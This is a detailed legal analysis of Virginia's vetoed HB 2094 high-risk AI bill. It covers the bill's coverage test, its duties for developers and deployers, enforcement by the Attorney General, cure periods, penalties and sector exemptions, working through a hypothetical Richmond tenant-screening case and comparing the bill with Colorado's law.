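# Enforcement, exemptions and amendments in HB 2094, Virginia's vetoed high-risk AI bill

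## What HB 2094 would have required, and of whom

House Bill 2094, the *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), was meant to keep machine-learning software from discriminating against Virginians when companies use it to decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat and a lawyer who had worked in the technology industry, sponsored it. Both chambers of the Virginia General Assembly passed it narrowly in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, and it never took effect.

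Few openly opposed the bill's aim. In *Governor's Veto* (2025), Governor Youngkin endorsed "responsible governance" of AI but called this framework burdensome and argued that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and the Consumer Federation of America told state senators that they wholeheartedly supported the bill's goal, but asked them to vote against it unless it was amended, arguing that its exemptions were too broad and its enforcement too weak. Maldonado conceded in Pluribus News' *Q&A* that some people would always find the bill too friendly to industry, since it gave injured people no right to sue. The dispute therefore centered on exemptions and enforcement, mostly on how many companies the bill would bind and what would happen to one that broke it.

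### Origins in Virginia and Colorado

Maldonado's earlier bill, HB 747, the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024), went no further than a House committee, which rewrote it on February 5, 2024 and carried it over to the next year. It already contained much of HB 2094, including separate duties for the makers and users of a system, a compulsory impact assessment, and enforcement by the Attorney General alone. HB 747 applied to systems that made an important decision on their own or were a "controlling factor" in one, a term it did not define.

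HB 2094 also drew on Colorado's SB 24-205, which became law in May 2024. The Transparency Coalition's *Victory in Virginia* (2025), from a nonprofit that testified for the bill, described HB 2094 as modeled on the Colorado act, and their shared vocabulary strongly supports that. But the influence may not have run only from Colorado to Virginia. Maldonado's HB 747 came three months before Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205, and Pluribus News credited it with becoming a model for other states. Maldonado also helped steer a bipartisan working group in which lawmakers from many states compared AI bills.

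Colorado's law never came into force. The legislature postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, and a federal court then barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it until new rules were ready and the court had ruled in a suit between the company X.AI and the state, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), which became law on May 14, 2026, with its main duties due to start on January 1, 2027. In late October, the US Chamber of Commerce was still contesting the draft rules in a letter by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

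### Developers, deployers and consumers

HB 2094 put duties on two kinds of business. A developer was anyone doing business in Virginia who built a high-risk AI system, or substantially modified one, and made it available to others there. A deployer was anyone doing business in Virginia who used such a system to make a "consequential decision" in the state. That term meant a decision with a material legal effect, or a similarly significant one, on whether a consumer got any of nine things:

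1. parole, probation, a pardon or another release from custody or court supervision
2. enrollment in education, or an educational opportunity
3. access to employment
4. a financial or lending service
5. access to health care
6. housing
7. insurance
8. marital status
9. a legal service

HB 2094 treated a decision as consequential only if it concerned "provision or denial." *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, pointed out that Colorado's act also covered decisions about cost and terms, and about essential government services. A Virginia landlord could therefore have let software set a higher deposit for some tenants without making a consequential decision, so long as the deposit was not so high that it amounted to a refusal.

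The first item on the list is also narrow. Read literally, it would have applied to little beyond private contractors. Public bodies decide parole and pardons, and the bill excluded governments from its definition of a "person", so a parole board could not have been a deployer. A vendor that sold only to parole boards might not have been a developer either, because a developer had to supply deployers or consumers.

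The definition of "consumer" caused more argument. It covered a Virginia resident acting "only in an individual or household context" and excluded anyone acting in a commercial or employment context, yet "access to employment" was on the list. Law firms interpreted this in three different ways. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* read the definition as creating a carve-out for employers using AI. Saul Ewing's *Virginia Passes Second Of Its Kind AI Anti-Discrimination Statute* said the bill would probably have covered both hiring and firing. Ogletree Deakins, an employment firm, considered job applicants consumers because they look for work on their own account, but thought that employees whose output the company's software measures probably were not.

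Ogletree's reading fits the text best. WilmerHale's would leave the words "access to employment" without effect, and it fits poorly with another clause, which kept certain federally acquired systems within the bill when they helped decide about employment or housing. The bill would also have required courts to read its consumer protections broadly. It is harder to argue that the bill covered firing, since a worker who loses a job is in an employment context under any ordinary meaning of the words. Hiring software would therefore probably have been covered, and software for promotion or dismissal probably not. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America had asked senators to strike the exclusion to protect workers. But the bill never defined "employment context", and an employer with a résumé-screening tool could have plausibly argued in court that the exclusion applied.

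### The coverage test

Whether a particular piece of software was "high-risk" depended on three definitions, each of which leaned on the next.

- A high-risk system was one "specifically intended" either to reach a consequential decision on its own or to be a "substantial factor" in it.
- A substantial factor was something an AI system generated that could alter the outcome and that served as the "principal basis" for the decision.
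- Principal basis meant using the output of a high-risk system to decide without human review, oversight, involvement or intervention, or without "meaningful consideration by a human".

The definitions are circular, because "principal basis" refers to the output of a high-risk system, which is what the three definitions are supposed to identify. A court would presumably have ignored the stray "high-risk". More importantly, the bill departed from the ordinary meaning of "principal basis". A score can be the main reason for a decision even if a person studies it carefully first, but under HB 2094 the weight of the score would have made no difference once a human had given the matter real thought. Colorado's 2024 act set a much lower threshold, under which an output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing it.

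A hypothetical property company in Richmond buys tenant-screening software from an outside vendor. (Consumer Reports (2025), the consumer advocacy group, used a landlord rating a housing applicant as an example in its letter to the senators.) The software reads the application, pulls credit and eviction records, and returns a score out of 100. An applicant scores 52, below the company's pass mark of 60.

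Suppose the company has set the software to send a refusal to everyone who scores below 60, and no one looks at the file of an applicant who scored 52. The score is then the principal basis for the decision. If the software was intended for that use, it is high-risk, and the company owes every duty in the bill. If instead a leasing manager opens the file, phones the previous landlord, weighs what she hears against the score, and decides to refuse, a human has given the matter meaningful consideration. The score is then no longer a substantial factor, and the company owes nothing under the bill, although the applicant has the same score and is still refused.

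The bill is unclear about software whose recommendations a manager approves with hardly any thought, for example by clicking "confirm" on forty of them before lunch. The relevant wording covers decisions made "without" human involvement "or" meaningful human consideration. If both must be missing, the manager's click takes the software outside the bill. If lacking either one is enough, the software stays inside. Lawyers often settle such questions by preferring the reading that gives every word an effect, but that doesn't help here. A decision with no human involvement never has meaningful human consideration either, so one of the two phrases is redundant on either reading. The instruction to read protections broadly favors covering the software, and that is probably the better view.

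HB 2094 did not specify how much human attention would count as meaningful. California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, are more specific. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explained in *A view from DC* that those rules require a human reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

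The bill did not directly specify whose intention counted under the phrase "specifically intended". Consumer Reports took it to be the developer's, and warned that a developer could sidestep the law by marketing its product as "assisting" in decisions. On that reading, the Richmond vendor could keep its software from being high-risk by adding a line to the manual telling landlords to use their own judgment, even if the landlord refuses people automatically. If the landlord's intention counts, the automatic refusal is good evidence of it. The bill's definition of "substantial factor" included "any use" of an AI output as the principal basis for a decision, which suggests that the deployer's actual use matters. A vendor could still have relied on a separate exclusion for systems that only perform a "preparatory task".

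The biggest problem for enforcement is that companies would have applied this test to themselves. A landlord who concluded that the score was not the principal basis would also no longer have owed the disclosures that might have shown that conclusion to be wrong. Consumer Reports pointed to New York City's Local Law 144, which used similar language. Researchers at Cornell University found very little compliance with that law and attributed this partly to its definition. Their evidence concerns a different law, but it is hard to see why Virginia companies would have behaved differently.

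### The duties

Developers and deployers of a covered system would have owed consumers a duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, covering any risk of it that they knew about or should have foreseen. The bill defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in *unlawful* differential treatment or impact on the basis of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. It therefore made no new kind of discrimination illegal, but it would have required companies to check in advance for kinds that already were. Maldonado compared this to the quality checks that software makers already run. Developers' duty covered only a system's intended and contracted uses.

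Consumer Reports wanted the bill to prohibit discrimination outright. It objected that a company could take reasonable care, discriminate anyway and still comply, and it worried that a finding of compliance would complicate an ordinary civil rights case about the same tool. The enrolled text partly addressed that worry by providing that compliance would not excuse anyone from liability under existing laws.

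HB 2094 would mainly have required developers to provide documentation. Before supplying a system, they would have had to give the deployer a statement of its intended uses, an account of its limitations and discrimination risks, a description of how they had evaluated it and what they had done to reduce those risks, and guidance on how to monitor it. The documentation had to be sufficient for the deployer to complete its own assessment. Consumer Reports had asked for a duty to test for disparate impact (worse results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intends them), but the bill did not include an explicit one. The bill also included a labeling duty for high-risk systems that generate synthetic images, audio or video.

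Deployers would have had more to do than developers, although Maldonado had told Pluribus News that "we are focusing first on developers". Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it* that even the Transparency Coalition, which was friendly to the bill, thought it might shift too many obligations onto deployers. Each deployer would have needed a risk management policy and program reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would also have needed an impact assessment before first using the system and again before relying on a significant update. The property company in Richmond would have had to write down the screening software's purpose, its input data and outputs, whether it risked discriminating and what anyone had done about that, how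 well it performed, and how the company monitored it once it was in use. The company would have had to keep these records, including the raw data from performance tests, for at least three years after it stopped using the software.

The bill would have required a deployer to give consumers a notice describing the system and the decision, but only if the deployer used the system "to interact with a consumer". This left a gap because, as Consumer Reports observed, a housing applicant usually deals with the landlord and never touches the software. The Richmond applicant might therefore have received no notice beforehand. Maldonado's own HB 747 had gone further, requiring notice whenever a deployer used a high-risk system to make a consequential decision about someone.

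An applicant would have had more rights after a refusal. If an adverse decision relied on personal data that the consumer hadn't directly provided, the deployer would have had to give the main reasons, the system's role in the decision, and the type and source of the data. It would also have had to let the consumer correct errors, under Virginia's existing privacy law, and appeal. For the Richmond applicant, the credit and eviction records would have triggered all these duties. A landlord who scored only the applicant's own answers on a form would have had none of them. The appeal had to allow for human review where that was technically reasonable and practicable, but a deployer could refuse to offer an appeal if it was "not in the best interest of the consumer", for instance where delay might endanger someone's life.

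These duties were to begin on July 1, 2026, a day after the postponed start date that Colorado's act never reached.

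## How the Attorney General would have enforced the bill, and how firms could avoid liability

HB 2094 would have given the Attorney General "exclusive authority" to enforce it, so a case would have begun only when that office learned of a problem. Colorado's 2024 act required developers to pass on any credible report of algorithmic discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024). HB 2094 had no such requirement, and companies would not have routinely filed their impact assessments with the state. Virginia's Attorney General would probably have relied on complaints, perhaps from an applicant who thought the Richmond landlord's reasons for refusing her sounded odd.

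### Investigation

If the Attorney General had "reasonable cause" to believe that a company was violating the bill, the office could have issued a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information before any lawsuit. The procedure came from Virginia's antitrust law. The Code of Virginia's *Investigation by Attorney General of suspected violations; civil investigative demand to witnesses* allows the office to summon witnesses, question them under oath, require documents and send written questions. The recipient gets at least 20 days to produce documents and can ask a Richmond court to narrow or cancel the demand. An individual who refuses to cooperate commits a misdemeanor and risks up to a year in jail.

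The Transparency Coalition's summary and Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Poised to Become Second State to Enact Comprehensive AI Legislation* described this demand as a required step before enforcement. The bill as passed only "empowered" the Attorney General to issue one, so an Attorney General who already had the evidence could have skipped it.

The Richmond landlord would have had to hand over its risk management policy, impact assessment and related records if they were relevant to the investigation. A landlord that had never written an assessment would have largely conceded that part of the case in its first reply.

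Discrimination would have been harder to prove because a company could withhold trade secrets even from the Attorney General, as long as it gave that as its reason. The bill's definition of a trade secret included any formula, program or method that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. That probably describes the scoring formula in most commercial screening software. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the Attorney General's office "is not a competitive threat to companies". The objection is stronger because the bill exempted material that companies gave the office from Virginia's freedom of information law, and the antitrust procedure makes it a misdemeanor for the office to breach the secrecy of an investigation.

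EPIC (2025) and the Consumer Federation of America went further, telling senators that companies could also withhold from the Attorney General anything they deemed confidential or proprietary, or thought might create a security risk. That is doubtful, because those wider exceptions applied to disclosures under the sections on developers' and deployers' duties, which mostly concern customers and consumers. The enforcement section had its own, shorter list, covering trade secrets and information that state or federal law already protects. A company claiming an exemption would also have had to prove that it applied. The Attorney General could still have demanded the list of applicants with their dates of birth, scores and outcomes. That would show whether the software refused older people far more often than younger ones, even if nobody outside the vendor knew why.

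### Two chances to fix a violation

HB 2094 had two 45-day rules. One was a defense for a company that caught its own violation, and the other was a notice that the Attorney General could choose to send.

To use the self-reporting defense, a company would have had to discover a violation "through red-teaming or other method" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to expose its faults). Within 45 days, it would have had to fix the violation, notify the Attorney General, and provide evidence that it had mitigated any harm. It also had to comply with the rest of the bill. Because this was an affirmative defense, the company would have had to prove each element in court. A landlord that noticed it lacked an impact assessment and wrote one within a month would still have lost the defense if it also lacked a risk management policy.

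The defense also did not require the company to find the violation before the Attorney General did. A landlord that first heard of the bill when an investigative demand arrived could have argued that the demand was an "other method" of discovering the violation. The wording allows that argument, though a judge might well have rejected it because it would extend a reward for self-policing to companies that had simply been caught.

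The cure notice worked differently. Before suing, the Attorney General had to determine, in consultation with the company, whether it was possible to cure the violation. If it was, the office "may" have sent a notice allowing 45 days from receipt. In deciding whether to do so, it had to consider six factors:

- the number of violations
- the company's size and complexity
- the nature and extent of its business
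- the likelihood of injury to the public
- the safety of people or property
- whether human or technical error had probably caused the violation

The bill would have entitled employers only to a consultation with the Attorney General, not a cure period, although Fisher Phillips' *Virginia Lawmakers Pass AI Discrimination Law* said they "would get 45 days to cure violations" before facing enforcement. Virginia's consumer privacy law does guarantee a cure period. Under the Code of Virginia's *Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses*, the Attorney General must give 30 days' notice before any action and cannot sue a company that fixes the violation and promises in writing not to repeat it.

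Consumer Reports wanted senators to delete the cure provision. It argued that attorneys general can already drop a weak case, and that cure provisions create "perverse incentives", presumably because a company can safely ignore a law until it gets written notice of a violation. This seems right about the privacy law, but the argument is weaker against HB 2094, because a company that did nothing could not have counted on being offered 45 days to fix a violation.

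Businesses had reason to dislike the same word "may". Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about Colorado's draft rules, objected that a policy of restraint "does not bind future enforcement decisions" and gives companies nothing to plan around. Crenshaw asked Colorado to put the policy in the rules themselves and add a notice-and-cure mechanism, so that companies would not be punished as "knowing" or "repeated" violators for isolated errors. Colorado's replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), already gave companies more than HB 2094 would have. It requires the attorney general to send a notice giving a company 60 days to fix a violation if the office thinks a cure is possible, except for knowing or repeated violations. That rule expires in 2030.

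Virginia's bill left unclear whether its cure notice applied to penalties. The notice clause covered an action "pursuant to subsection C", which authorized suits for an injunction, a court order to stop the violation, while penalties were in subsection D. The landlord might receive a notice, complete its missing assessment within 45 days, and then be sued for penalties over the decisions it made beforehand. The cure would end the matter, at least by implication, if the clause covers penalty claims, but the landlord may still owe money if it covers only injunctions.

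Two provisions give the narrower reading some support. The self-reporting defense applied to any action under the whole enforcement section, so the drafters could have written the cure clause just as broadly. Virginia's ticket resale law, in the Code of Virginia's *Enforcement; penalties*, authorizes the Attorney General in a single sentence to sue for both an injunction and a penalty. But subsection C was the only part of HB 2094 that expressly authorized a lawsuit, and subsection D left the fees and costs to "the court", presumably the one already hearing that suit. The cure notice therefore probably covered both injunctions and penalties, though an Attorney General who wanted to punish past conduct would have had a reasonable argument that it didn't.

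### What a violation would have cost

The Attorney General could have asked the circuit court for an injunction even if another legal remedy would have been adequate. Plaintiffs often have to show that other legal remedies are inadequate. An injunction might have required the landlord to switch off the software until the landlord had completed an assessment.

HB 2094 set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $1,000 to $10,000 for a willful one. The violator would also have owed reasonable attorney fees, expenses and costs. Andrews reported a single range of $1,000 to $10,000, which applies only to willful violations. The bill did not define "willfully". Under the Code of Virginia's *Civil penalties; attorney fees*, which covers the state's general consumer protection act, it is initial evidence of willfulness if a business continues its conduct after receiving a certified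 letter from the Attorney General. HB 2094 had no equivalent provision, although a firm that ignored a cure notice would have struggled to argue that its violation was not willful.

Suppose a Richmond landlord has run 200 applicants through screening software that automatically refuses anyone who scores below 60, and has never done an impact assessment. HB 2094 provided that each violation "shall constitute a separate violation", but it did not settle whether the landlord had committed one violation or 200.

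| How a court counts | Ordinary violation | Willful violation |
|---|---|---|
| One per system | up to $1,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| One per applicant | up to $200,000 | $200,000 to $2,000,000 |

These figures exclude fees and costs, and they cover only the missing assessment. A missing risk management policy would have been a further violation.

The wording slightly favors counting a violation for each applicant rather than each system. The bill prohibited using a high-risk system "to make a consequential decision" without an assessment, so the landlord arguably broke the rule every time it decided about someone. Approvals count too, since the definition covered both provision and denial. The argument for counting systems is that the landlord failed to write a single document. A judge who found 200 willful violations would have had to impose at least $200,000 for that failure, and might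 have counted only one violation to avoid doing so.

Colorado's law is clearer about how to count violations, and its penalties are higher. The state's penalty statute, as published by FindLaw, counts a separate violation for "each consumer or transaction involved" and allows up to $20,000 for each. The 2024 act also required impact assessments, so a landlord who did the same thing there could have faced up to $4 million in penalties.

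The Attorney General's office expected to need at least two assistant attorneys general and one senior paralegal or investigator, at $425,475 a year from July 2026, according to the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). If courts had counted violations by system, the state would have needed 426 maximum ordinary penalties a year to match that cost. If they had counted by applicant, penalties from three landlords like this one would have been enough. States don't enforce laws for profit, and HB 2094 directed its penalties to the Literary Fund, which supports public schools, rather than to the office. Still, a $1,000 maximum would rarely have justified a lawsuit for the money alone. It would probably also have been less than the price of a competent assessment, so a landlord deciding whether to comply would have had more to fear from having to pay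 the state's legal fees.

Colorado budgeted for fewer than three people to enforce its own law. Its legislative staff expected the attorney general to enforce the 2024 act with existing funding, and district attorneys could also bring cases. The replacement law provided $46,190 and four-tenths of a position.

Virginia's own laws are a fairer comparison for HB 2094's penalties. The state's privacy law allows up to $7,500 per violation, whether or not the violation is willful, and the money goes into a fund for enforcement. The general consumer protection act usually allows up to $2,500, and only for willful violations. HB 2094 would therefore have punished deliberate violators more severely than either law. It would have punished careless violators much less severely than the privacy law does once that law's cure period has ended.

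### Presumptions in a company's favor

A company could also have avoided liability by showing that it had followed the bill's procedures. In an enforcement action by the Attorney General, a court would have had to presume that a developer or deployer had used reasonable care if it had complied with the section that applied to it. Read literally, the clause was circular, because each section also contained the duty of care, so a company would have had to prove its care before the court could presume it. A court would surely have read the clause as referring to the other requirements in each section.

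EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked senators to remove the presumptions. EPIC's *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) said companies could avoid liability for discriminating if they met the documentation requirements. This overstates how easily they could avoid it, because deployers also had to give consumers notices, explanations and appeals. The presumption was also rebuttable. The Attorney General could have defeated it with, for example, emails showing that the Richmond landlord knew the software was rejecting older applicants unfairly and kept using it.

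Consumer Reports made a better argument. It pointed out that without the presumption, courts could expect more of companies as testing AI for bias became easier and cheaper. The presumption would have let a company that had completed the steps listed in 2025 start with an advantage for as long as the law stayed the same. The Attorney General could still have argued that reasonable care had come to require more, but three staff members would have had to prove it without being able to see the vendor's formula.

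The bill would also have required courts to presume that a high-risk system met its "related requirements" if the system was "in conformity with" the latest AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how organizations manage AI), or with another nationally or internationally recognized framework, "or parts thereof".

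"Parts thereof" would have let a company claim credit for following only the easiest chapter of a framework, but the word "related" limits this loophole. A landlord that followed only NIST's advice on measuring performance would presumably have earned the presumption for measuring performance, but not for explaining refusals to applicants. The option to use "another" recognized framework is more worrying. Such a framework had to be at least as strict as the bill if a deployer based its risk management program on it, but not if a company used it to claim the presumption.

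The two presumptions could also have worked together. A company whose system conformed to the NIST framework could have used that to show it met the related requirements, and then used its compliance with them to show reasonable care. This would have been little help to the landlord with no impact assessment, because courts ordinarily let the other side rebut a presumption, and the Attorney General could have done so by asking for the document.

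Deployers could also have met HB 2094's impact assessment requirement with an assessment written to comply with another law, if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". One assessment could have covered a set of comparable systems. This seems sensible, because it would have saved companies from writing the same analysis twice, and the Attorney General could still have challenged an assessment that was too thin.

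Supporters valued the standards mainly for their clarity. Adam Cappio of the Transparency Coalition argued, in a statement that Andrews quoted, that naming NIST and ISO "makes clear to the industry what is required". An op-ed in Cardinal News (2025) defended the whole bill on the grounds that it was drafted with industry input to protect companies' ability to take risks. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told a Senate committee that they supported the amended version. Maldonado told the same committee that every stakeholder who had approached its members "got something out of this bill" and had also failed to get something into it. Colorado has since dropped the duty of care, which makes such a presumption unnecessary there, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

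### Private lawsuits

HB 2094 created no private right of action. If the Attorney General had declined to pursue the Richmond landlord, a refused applicant could not have sued over the missing impact assessment. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America wanted consumers to have that right, which they called "a traditional remedy for violations of consumer protection laws". The Code of Virginia's *Individual action for damages or penalty* already allows anyone who suffers a loss from a violation of the state's consumer protection act to recover their actual damages or $500, whichever is greater. A similar clause in HB 2094 would have exposed companies to far more potential plaintiffs, although an applicant would still have had to show that the missing assessment caused her a loss.

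HB 2094 would not have given individuals a new right to sue, but it would have preserved their existing rights. After the bill passed, EPIC wrote that it "restricts individuals' rights to sue companies that discriminate against them", which is wrong if it refers to existing rights. The clause that kept companies liable under existing laws also provided that complying with HB 2094 would not "preempt, limit, or displace" causes of action that existed before July 1, 2026. A rental applicant with a claim under fair housing law, for example, could still have sued the landlord. The landlord could not have relied on the presumption of reasonable care, because it applied only when the Attorney General sued.

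Virginia's privacy law bars people from using a violation as the basis for a suit "under any other law". HB 2094 had no such wording, so a lawyer could have tried citing the landlord's missing assessment as evidence of carelessness in another lawsuit, though a court might not have accepted it.

Because the bill preserved claims under existing law, a company could have faced two sets of rules over the same software. Consumer Reports feared that judges' rulings under HB 2094 would "bleed into" their reading of older civil rights laws and weaken those laws. The clause preserving existing claims could not have fully prevented that, because it did not control how judges reason about them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted more time to examine whether the bill's liability and impact assessment provisions conflicted with existing Virginia law. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that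 opposed the bill, argued that remedies for discrimination should be the same online and offline.

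## Which sectors, systems and small firms were exempt

A company could have avoided all of these duties and penalties if an exemption covered it or its software. The bill that the Virginia General Assembly passed had dozens of exemptions. Some excluded systems from the definition of "high-risk", while others exempted particular activities or whole industries.

### Tasks and technologies outside the definition

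A system was not high-risk if its developer or user intended it to do one of four things:

- perform a "narrow procedural task"
- improve the result of something a human had already finished
- detect patterns in decisions, or departures from those patterns
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision

The bill defined none of these. Sorting rental applications by date is surely a "narrow procedural task", but Consumer Reports' letter to senators, *House Bill 2094* (2025), warned that the phrase might also cover scoring résumés or housing applicants. It asked them to delete all four exclusions, arguing that the bill already listed harmless tools such as spell-checkers by name.

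The exclusion for preparatory tasks seems more dangerous, because a score almost always comes before a decision. The Richmond vendor could say that its software only prepares a file for the leasing manager. That argument fails if the landlord has set the software to refuse people automatically, because no later assessment follows. The argument is stronger if a manager clicks "confirm" on every score, but the bill's coverage test was also least clear in that case.

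The bill also excluded nineteen technologies. Most of them, including calculators, firewalls, web hosting and video games, would rarely decide whether someone gets a home or a loan. Anti-fraud software might, and the bill excluded it unless it used facial recognition. The definition of facial recognition covered only attempts to identify an unknown person and left out "facial verification", such as comparing an applicant's selfie with her driver's license. The bill therefore would not have applied if a landlord's anti-fraud software had wrongly rejected her, with no human involved, because the two pictures didn't seem to match.

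A separate exclusion covered technology, such as chatbots, that talks with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer their questions or make recommendations, provided that an acceptable use policy prohibited discriminatory or unlawful content. The exclusion applied even if the chatbot violated that policy. A chatbot that tells renters which apartments are available would easily fit the exclusion. One that asks about their income and turns some of them away does more than inform them, and a court could well have found that the bill covered it.

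The definition of algorithmic discrimination also excluded testing a company's own system for bias, expanding a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and the acts of genuinely private clubs. In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB2094*, Stefan Padfield of the National Center for Public Policy Research attacked the diversity provision as permission to discriminate, but the bill could not have given that permission because it left claims under existing civil rights law intact.

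### Protected activities

Section 59.1-610 listed activities that the bill would not "restrict". Many were routine, such as obeying other laws, cooperating with the police, recalling a product or defending a lawsuit. Others were very broad, such as providing a product or service "specifically requested by a consumer" or taking steps at a consumer's request before entering into a contract.

Nearly every decision the bill covered starts with a request. The Richmond applicant, for example, asked for an apartment, and scoring her application was arguably a step toward the lease she wanted. On that reading, the exemption would have applied to most of the decisions the bill was meant to regulate.

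A court would almost certainly have rejected this argument. The bill protected a company's *ability* to provide the service, and a landlord who has to write an impact assessment can still rent out apartments. Virginia's consumer privacy law contains a very similar list, which makes more sense there because a store that has to limit its use of personal data still needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel. The list fits badly in a bill about automated decisions, because the request and the regulated decision are usually part of the same transaction.

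Some of the narrower protections might have been more useful to companies. The one for preventing and detecting fraud had no condition about facial recognition, so a company whose anti-fraud software identified strangers by their faces could have tried it instead. Another covered "internal operations" that a consumer would reasonably expect. A landlord might have used it for credit checks, which most rental applicants expect. The bill also ruled out any obligation that would adversely affect anyone's freedom of speech, so a vendor could have argued that it didn't have to describe its product's discrimination risks.

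The bill protected scientific studies in the public interest if an independent board oversaw them, and it did not cover prototypes not yet supplied to deployers or consumers. It also exempted development inside a government-supervised "sandbox", a controlled setting for testing, but only if the system was "in compliance with the provisions of this chapter". Taken literally, this condition limited the exemption to developers who were already following the bill's rules.

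### Banks and insurers

As filed on January 7, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) would have treated a bank or credit union as compliant only if a financial regulator examined it under AI rules at least as strict as the bill's own. Those rules also had to require the bank or credit union to audit its AI regularly for compliance with antidiscrimination law and to mitigate any discrimination that the AI caused or might foreseeably cause.

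A House committee removed these conditions on January 27. Its substitute, also titled *House Bill No. 2094* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025), covered any bank under the jurisdiction of a state or federal regulator "under any published guidance or regulations" that apply to high-risk AI "and such guidance or regulations". The sentence ends there, and the requirement that the guidance or regulations had to meet is missing. The substitute also added mortgage lenders and savings institutions. A draft considered in the Senate on February 12 added the banks' service providers. Both chambers passed the bill with the sentence still incomplete.

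The drafters may have meant the clause for banks to end like the one for insurers directly below it, which refers to guidance or regulations that "aid in the prevention and mitigation of algorithmic discrimination". A judge could have added those words or ignored the fragment. Ignoring it would have been simpler, and would have exempted a bank as soon as any published guidance, however weak, applied to its AI. The judge would have had little reason to restore the original conditions, since the legislature had removed them.

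Adding service providers created another problem, because the clause did not expressly limit their exemption to the work they did for banks. If the Richmond vendor also sold credit-scoring software to a bank, it could have claimed that its obligations were "deemed satisfied" for its tenant-screening software too. A court that read exemptions narrowly, as the bill instructed, would probably have limited the exemption to the banking product, but the text left the question open to dispute.

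Insurers had an easier condition to meet. The bill exempted them if Virginia's insurance regulator, the State Corporation Commission, or a comparable federal regulator supervised them and could examine them under existing laws against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. This probably covered almost every insurer licensed in the state, even though the bill listed insurance among its consequential decisions. The exemption also covered systems that other companies built for insurers, but only for use in the insurance business.

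The bill did not limit the exemption for insurers themselves to particular uses of software. It exempted "any insurer", which could be read to include an insurer's hiring software. The bank clause likewise treated the bank's obligations as met regardless of what the software was for.

The bill would still have covered some financial companies, such as an online personal lender that is not a bank or a bank's affiliate or service provider. The Electronic Transactions Association, which represents payments companies, asked delegates to remove financial services from the list of consequential decisions. It said its members already had to follow the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it feared that the bill would burden low-risk uses such as sorting expenses for tax purposes. The tax example is weak because software that sorts expenses doesn't decide whether anyone gets a financial service.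 The point about existing credit law is better, but that law also covers banks, and the introduced bill still expected banks to show that their regulators' AI rules were strict enough.

### Health care and federally approved systems

The health exemption applied to anyone who "facilitates or engages in" telehealth and to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Covered entities are mainly health plans and providers such as hospitals and doctors. To qualify, the company had to be providing either AI-generated recommendations that a health care provider must act on, or services that use AI for administration, quality measurement, security, or internal cost or performance improvement.

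It is unclear whether that condition applied to telehealth companies. If it did not, a hospital that offered video appointments would have been entirely exempt, even when it used software to screen job applicants. A company that only supplied the video link might have been exempt too, since it "facilitates" telehealth.

The grammar favors this broad reading, because the condition directly follows the words about covered entities. The history also favors it, because the introduced bill exempted only covered entities, with a similar condition attached, and the January 27 substitute inserted telehealth in front of them. But the bill's general instruction to read exemptions narrowly supports the other reading, and it is hard to predict which one a court would have chosen.

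The condition was not very demanding even where it clearly applied. The bill did not define an "administrative" function, so a health plan might have used that word for software that approves or denies treatment requests. Consumer Reports said it was unclear why HIPAA should matter, since it serves a different purpose. This seems right, because a hospital can keep a patient's records confidential and still use software that unfairly puts her at the back of the queue.

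Another exemption covered companies whose high-risk systems a federal agency had approved, certified, cleared or developed. Approval by an entity that the Federal Housing Finance Agency regulates, such as the mortgage buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had the same effect. A company could also qualify by meeting standards set by any of these bodies, but only if the standards were at least roughly as strict as the bill. Approved systems did not have to pass this test. A company whose diagnostic tool had federal clearance as safe and effective would therefore have been exempt, even if nobody had checked whether the tool worked worse for some groups of patients.

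The bill also exempted AI acquired "by or for the federal government", unless it was a high-risk system used in decisions about employment or housing. Its examples of federal agencies were the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and NASA. Consumer Reports questioned this exemption too. The exemption would have mattered most for contractors that help decide who gets health care, education or loans through federal programs.

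The bill did not cover state and local governments, but state agencies had AI rules of their own. According to the National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), Governor Youngkin's Executive Order 30 already required vendors to state agencies to meet standards on transparency, risk mitigation and data protection.

### Companies judging their own coverage

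As with the coverage test, companies would have decided for themselves whether an exemption applied. Critics' best evidence that self-assessment works badly came from New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audit results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), the Cornell study by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues that Consumer Reports cited, describes how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices.

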